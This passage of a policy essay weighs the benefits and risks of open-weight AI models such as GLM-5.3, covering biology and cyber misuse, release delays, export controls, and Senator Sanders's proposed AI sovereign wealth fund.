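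So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

The models tested also dated from mid-2025. If open models are usually two to six months behind closed ones, the best open models of late 2026 are well ahead of those tested. The participants were novices, so the result doesn't show how much the models would help a trained biologist with bad intentions. CAISI has found that Chinese developers take fewer precautions against biological misuse. In its July assessment, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

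A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. If an open model helped people make a biological weapon, the good intentions of almost all its other users would do little to offset the harm. Developers therefore have more reason to be cautious about biology than about hacking, even though the present evidence of harm is weaker for biology.

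### What defenders and other users gain

GLM-5.3's ability to find software vulnerabilities is useful to both attackers and defenders. Before publishing the weights, Z.ai worked with Chinese universities and security companies, using the model to search widely used software. They found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai classed 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, and some had been there for about 40 years.

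Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, so defenders can also benefit from a closed model. But Anthropic chose who could take part. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who write open-source software should have such tools too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for weaknesses, alongside GLM-5.3. Developers can rent GLM-5.3 for $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.

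Finding more suspected flaws is only useful if somebody has time to check them. The CyberGym paper reports that people checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed nine new vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 is probably more accurate than the models in that study, but a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings could still get more reports than they can read.

Privacy is another advantage. A company may not be allowed to send its source code, security logs or unpublished vulnerability reports to an outside supplier, but it can examine them with a model on its own machines. South Korean banks must keep their internal networks separate from the internet. After the breaches, the authorities considered relaxing that rule so banks could use AI for defence. An open-weight model could run inside the separated network without changing the rule.

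eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* adds that whoever runs a model privately takes over the supplier's duties, including access controls, logging, monitoring and testing. A bank can probably manage this, but a small business may do it worse than a hosting company would.

Safety researchers benefit as well. Some of AISI's work requires access to the weights. Open release also lets researchers in several countries examine a Chinese company's model without asking the company's permission. They can repeat one another's tests on the same version, because the developer cannot change it between tests. Outsiders can test a lab's unreleased models only as far as the lab allows.

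Independence from the supplier matters especially for security. A hospital that relies on a hosted model to check its systems would lose that protection if the supplier closed the service, whether by choice or on a foreign government's orders, as Fable's users found in June 2026.

### Filtering, delaying and restricting models

A developer might try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of a small model's training data. The model still did about as well on other subjects, and restoring the missing knowledge took a lot of further training. That makes filtering much more durable than teaching a model to refuse, though it doesn't help if the user supplies the missing documents. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because someone who understands code well enough to repair it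 can also see how to break it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 for programming and called its cyber skills "emergent".

Delay seems more useful for software, because defenders can do something with the time. Suppose the developers of a program need P days to fix a flaw, its users need U days to install the fix, and trusted defenders have the model D days before everyone else. The software remains exposed for

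P + U − D days

or not at all if D is large enough. With 30 days for each step, Z.ai's two weeks would leave people exposed for 46 days. A delay of two months would leave no gap. The real figures vary enormously, and some hospitals and factories take years to install updates. But two weeks is clearly too short for most of them, even if it was long by Chinese standards.

Export controls have so far affected closed models more directly than open ones. The June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable and Mythos was an export control from the US Commerce Department, and it covered even foreigners living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that such controls work only at the right chokepoints, because a developer loses control of the weights once it has published them. The department could cut off access to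 Fable through one company, but no company can cut off access to GLM-5.3, because its weights are public. Z.ai is on the department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading the weights it publishes.

Rules about what the government may buy are easier to enforce. The House chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of federal systems would protect those systems from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop a thief from using the same models to attack a bank. The chairmen also recommend sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, which would help against attackers whatever model they use.

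A ban on releasing very capable models would go furthest. It could bind American developers and hosting companies, but Chinese developers would be free to continue, and the copies of GLM-5.3 already on people's computers would still work. The ban might also face a court challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are less like speech because no person writes them, so a court could well decide that the First Amendment doesn't protect them.

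The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't forbid them to publish the weights.

The US government's actions in 2026 fell well short of a ban. CAISI tested the main Chinese models and published warnings, the Commerce Department temporarily restricted two closed American models, and the security agencies advised companies on how to resist distillation. The House chairmen want better defences and more American open models. If they succeed, everyone, including criminals, will have more capable models to choose from.

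### Whether restriction concentrates power

Companies that keep their models closed would benefit from restrictions on open ones. On August 17, three days after Z.ai's announcement, Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned about open models with hacking skills near the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic both make organisations register before using their best models for hacking, so they decide who gets the strongest tools for attack and defence. The US government showed in June that it could overrule them with a single directive. Either the company or the US government could have cut off a Korean bank that relied on one of those models.

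This worry is harder to dismiss because the best programming models also tend to be good at hacking, so a government can't easily restrict hacking ability alone. A permanent rule against open models above a certain level of cyber skill would in practice ban open models at the frontier.

A fixed delay would have a much smaller downside. Mozilla estimates that abilities double every 5.5 months, so a three-month lead gives closed models an advantage of about 1.5 times. Two more months of delay would raise that to about 1.9 times, and five more months to 2.7. A two-month delay seems reasonable to give defenders a head start, provided that progress stays at roughly this pace. If abilities started doubling every month, the same delay would multiply the closed developers' advantage by four.

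The delay would also have to give access to the right people. If only large American companies could use the model early, they would repair their own systems while everyone else remained vulnerable. Volunteers who maintain widely used software, and banks and hospitals abroad, need early access at least as much. An independent body should probably choose who gets it, since the developer may favor its own customers and the developer's rivals may prefer that nobody gets the model. The rule would have little effect unless China applied a similar one, because the strongest open models are Chinese.

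No such delay would be enough for a model that could reliably help a novice make a biological weapon. Keeping that model closed would leave its developer or a government with a dangerous amount of power, but someone could still supervise a few owners, which would be impossible with everyone who had downloaded it.

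## The Sanders bill: owning the companies instead of freeing the models

When a company releases a model openly, others can offer it too, which limits what the company can earn from it. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced on June 18, 2026, companies could instead keep their models closed and go on charging for them, but the American public would own half the shares. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a government.

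The bill is a long way from becoming law. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor and records no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, but the bill will lapse with the old Congress unless someone reintroduces it. Gioino's *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce a different bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

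### What companies would hand over

The tax applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robotics or "AI services". These services include developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer that published its weights would still owe the tax if its AI revenue passed the threshold. Chip makers and cloud companies, which earn much of the money when models are free, would also owe half their shares.

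Companies would give the Treasury newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. If the company was worth $1,000, each old share would fall from $10 to $5. The Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, so a founder whose special shares carried 60% of the votes would keep 30%. A company that paid too little would owe 60% of its shares instead of half.

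Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the idea behind the bill, point out in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that governments usually collect taxes in money but don't have to. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But half a company is worth far more than the shells, and shareholders would probably argue in court that the government had taken their property without compensation.

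A tax paid in shares has an advantage over a tax on profits, because shareholders gain when a company becomes more valuable, even if it spends all its revenue on chips. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, so a profits tax would have raised little or nothing from it. Yet investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, according to *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026).

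Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company would owe the fund more shares every time it issued new ones, even to its own staff. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and the fund already owns half. The company raises $10 billion by selling new shares, and must give the fund one new share for each one it sells. Of the resulting $110 billion company, the new investors own $10 billion, the fund owns $55 billion, and the earlier private shareholders own $45 billion, down from $50 billion. Those shareholders might still agree if they expected the new money to earn a great deal. But the rule would make it harder to raise money for training, especially for a young company that had just passed $200 million in sales and could not yet rely on its customers for funding.

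The bill would also make large companies separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. That could hurt open models, because Meta's AI business would lose the advertising revenue that lets it give models away. Read literally, the rule might also force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, because it bars any entity with other kinds of business from holding an AI company.

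### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would choose its members from lists that the Senate majority leader and the House Speaker provide, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same political party. Members could not own shares in AI companies, and could not work for one until five years after leaving the commission. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

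With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but not pass one. But some shareholders never vote, so the commission would often have a majority of the votes cast. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, which Sanders wrote before publishing the bill, promised the public equal representation on each company's board. The bill instead tells the commission to appoint as many directors as its shares allow, which could be more or fewer than half.

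These directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even if it reduced profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. They could therefore stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or spying on its users. But customers would depend on the company for access much as they do now.

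### What the fund would pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The sum is

payment per person = value of the fund × payout rate ÷ population

| Value of the fund | Payout rate | Total per year | For each of 340 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
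| $7 trillion | 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| $7 trillion | 4% | $280 billion | $824 |
| $3.5 trillion | 5% | $175 billion | $515 |
| $1.4 trillion | 5% | $70 billion | $206 |

Nobody would be entitled to these payments. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. Congress could use some or all of that money for health care, education or housing instead, and a cautious Congress might spend only 4%.

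The source of the cash is also unclear. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell its shares, so the fund would presumably rely on dividends from the companies. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because other shareholders own the other half. The companies could not then spend that money on training. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could regularly sell some shares or the government could borrow against them, and they think sales would not weaken the fund's influence. But if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.30), and the commission could no longer block decisions by itself.

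Sanders told Cappelletti that the public would not lose any money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". The government would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing companies. But people who relied on the payments would notice the loss. The yearly dividend that Alaska pays its residents from a fund built on oil revenue fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. A fund that held only AI companies could easily be more volatile than Alaska's.

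Open models could also reduce the fund's value, and this might be good for the public. Suppose competition from free models forces closed developers to cut their prices, saving customers $100 billion a year and reducing the fund's share of the companies' profits by $50 billion. Not everyone would gain, since many customers are businesses and some are abroad. Still, the fund would pay the most when closed companies' profits were highest, so it would be a kind of insurance in case open models fail to keep up.

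### A government that profits from closed models

Nathan Sanders and Schneier share the senator's aims but would rather have governments build public models. They object that owning the companies would give the government an interest in their profits. It might then relax regulations, suppress competition or encourage people to use AI where it isn't appropriate. Their example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns substantial stakes in oil companies. They argue that state ownership has not made the companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

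The same conflict would arise over open models. A government deciding whether to ban the release of very capable weights would know that a ban would raise the value of its own shares. Officials might believe the weights were dangerous, but it would be hard to tell whether they were acting to protect the public or to preserve a $350 billion payment.

Governments already have some interest in companies' profits because they tax them, and a 50% stake would make that interest much larger. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government also "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them" (Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). He adds that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI companies also used a public resource, the accumulated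 knowledge and work of humanity, mostly without asking or paying for it.

The economist Dean Baker admires Sanders but rejects the plan. In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he argues that Donald Trump is showing why the federal government should often stay out of running private businesses. Common Dreams reports that Baker would rely on higher corporate taxes, stricter antitrust enforcement and shorter working weeks.

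Ben Goertzel, who criticised Meta for keeping power over its agents, doesn't want a government to have that power either. He thinks people should develop human-level AI collaboratively, through open-source and decentralised projects (Miller, 2026, *Ben Goertzel Critiques Government Control of AI Companies*). The bill would concentrate power by giving the same seven commissioners half the votes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which now have different owners. It forbids them to coordinate competing companies, though the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the commission's directors have the same goals. But the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, and private shareholders could oppose it with the other half of the votes.

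Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) defends the plan. It gives three reasons for public ownership: people deserve some compensation for the material that AI companies trained on, shareholder votes would let the government steer the companies, and the public would receive income. The compensation argument is a good answer to those who say the companies owe the public nothing beyond ordinary taxes. But it doesn't show that shares are better than open models, because if companies built their models from everyone's work, they could also repay everyone by publishing the models. The voting argument depends on the government using its votes well, which Baker doubts.

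Companies may prefer to give the government a much smaller stake voluntarily. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of the stake's value each year would give each American about $7 annually. The Cato Institute estimates that the Trump administration already has stakes in about 20 companies (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*). Bearer-Friend and Polcz fear that a voluntary deal would get the companies lighter regulation and leave the public with non-voting shares. The government would then have a financial interest in the companies but no formal power to restrain them.

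### Everyone outside the United States

The bill's findings describe AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", but it would pay only people in the United States. A novelist in Kenya whose books were used to train a model would get nothing. If the fund instead divided $350 billion among all of the world's about 8.3 billion people, each would receive roughly $42 a year, which is little to most Americans but useful to the world's poorest people.

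Foreign customers would also help fund the American dividend through the prices they pay for closed models. The benefits of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 aren't restricted to one country, because a hosting company in Nairobi can sell access to it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop advanced AI under government regulation, with shares open to people and governments anywhere in the world. This would give other countries a reason to want the companies to succeed, which they might not have if the US government ran a national project. It would also be much easier to start than the Sanders fund, because many AI companies already sell shares to foreigners, and investors who pay for their shares provide money for training.

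One objection is that people with money would gain the most. If the shares rose tenfold, someone who had invested $100,000 would gain $900,000, while someone who could spare only $10 would gain $90. Many people have no savings to invest. Governments could buy shares on their behalf, but rich countries could buy far more than poor ones.

Buyers would also pay the market price, which already reflects the profits investors expect, so they would do unusually well only if AI companies earned more than that. The Sanders fund would get its shares for free and could pay every American the same amount, but it would take those shares from existing owners, including foreign ones.

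Bostrom's plan would do little to spread control, because votes normally go with shares. The largest investors would have the most say, and most of them would probably want the models to stay closed.

### Combining public shares with open models

The commission could use its votes to open the models. The bill doesn't require this, but fair competition is one of the commission's goals, and its directors may put that goal ahead of profits. They could press each company to publish its models a few months after launch. Publishing would make little difference unless the delay was short, since open models usually reach the same level on public tests within two to six months. Some models would also be too dangerous to publish.

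The fund would lose some income from the developers, but its total loss might be smaller than expected because it would also own half of the chip makers and large cloud companies. Nathan Sanders and Schneier value Nvidia at about $5 trillion, so the fund's half would be worth about $2.5 trillion, more than a third of the $7 trillion fund. People need Nvidia's chips to run open models too.

Congress could also use part of the payout to train a public model. A tenth of the $350 billion a year would provide $35 billion, close to the roughly $40 billion Anthropic now spends on compute. That would take about $103 from each American's $1,029 dividend. The bill currently reserves the money for direct payments and living standards, so Congress would have to add this use to the bill. But closed companies' profits would then pay for an open competitor, solving the funding problem that has held back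 Apertus and Olmo.

The government would then own half of the companies its model was competing against. If the public model took their customers, the fund would shrink, and politicians might be tempted to cut the model's budget to protect the dividend. It would be harder to cut the budget of a separate laboratory with several years of guaranteed funding and a legal duty to publish. The laboratory would also need its own reserved chips, because the companies selling chips would have the same shareholders as its rivals.
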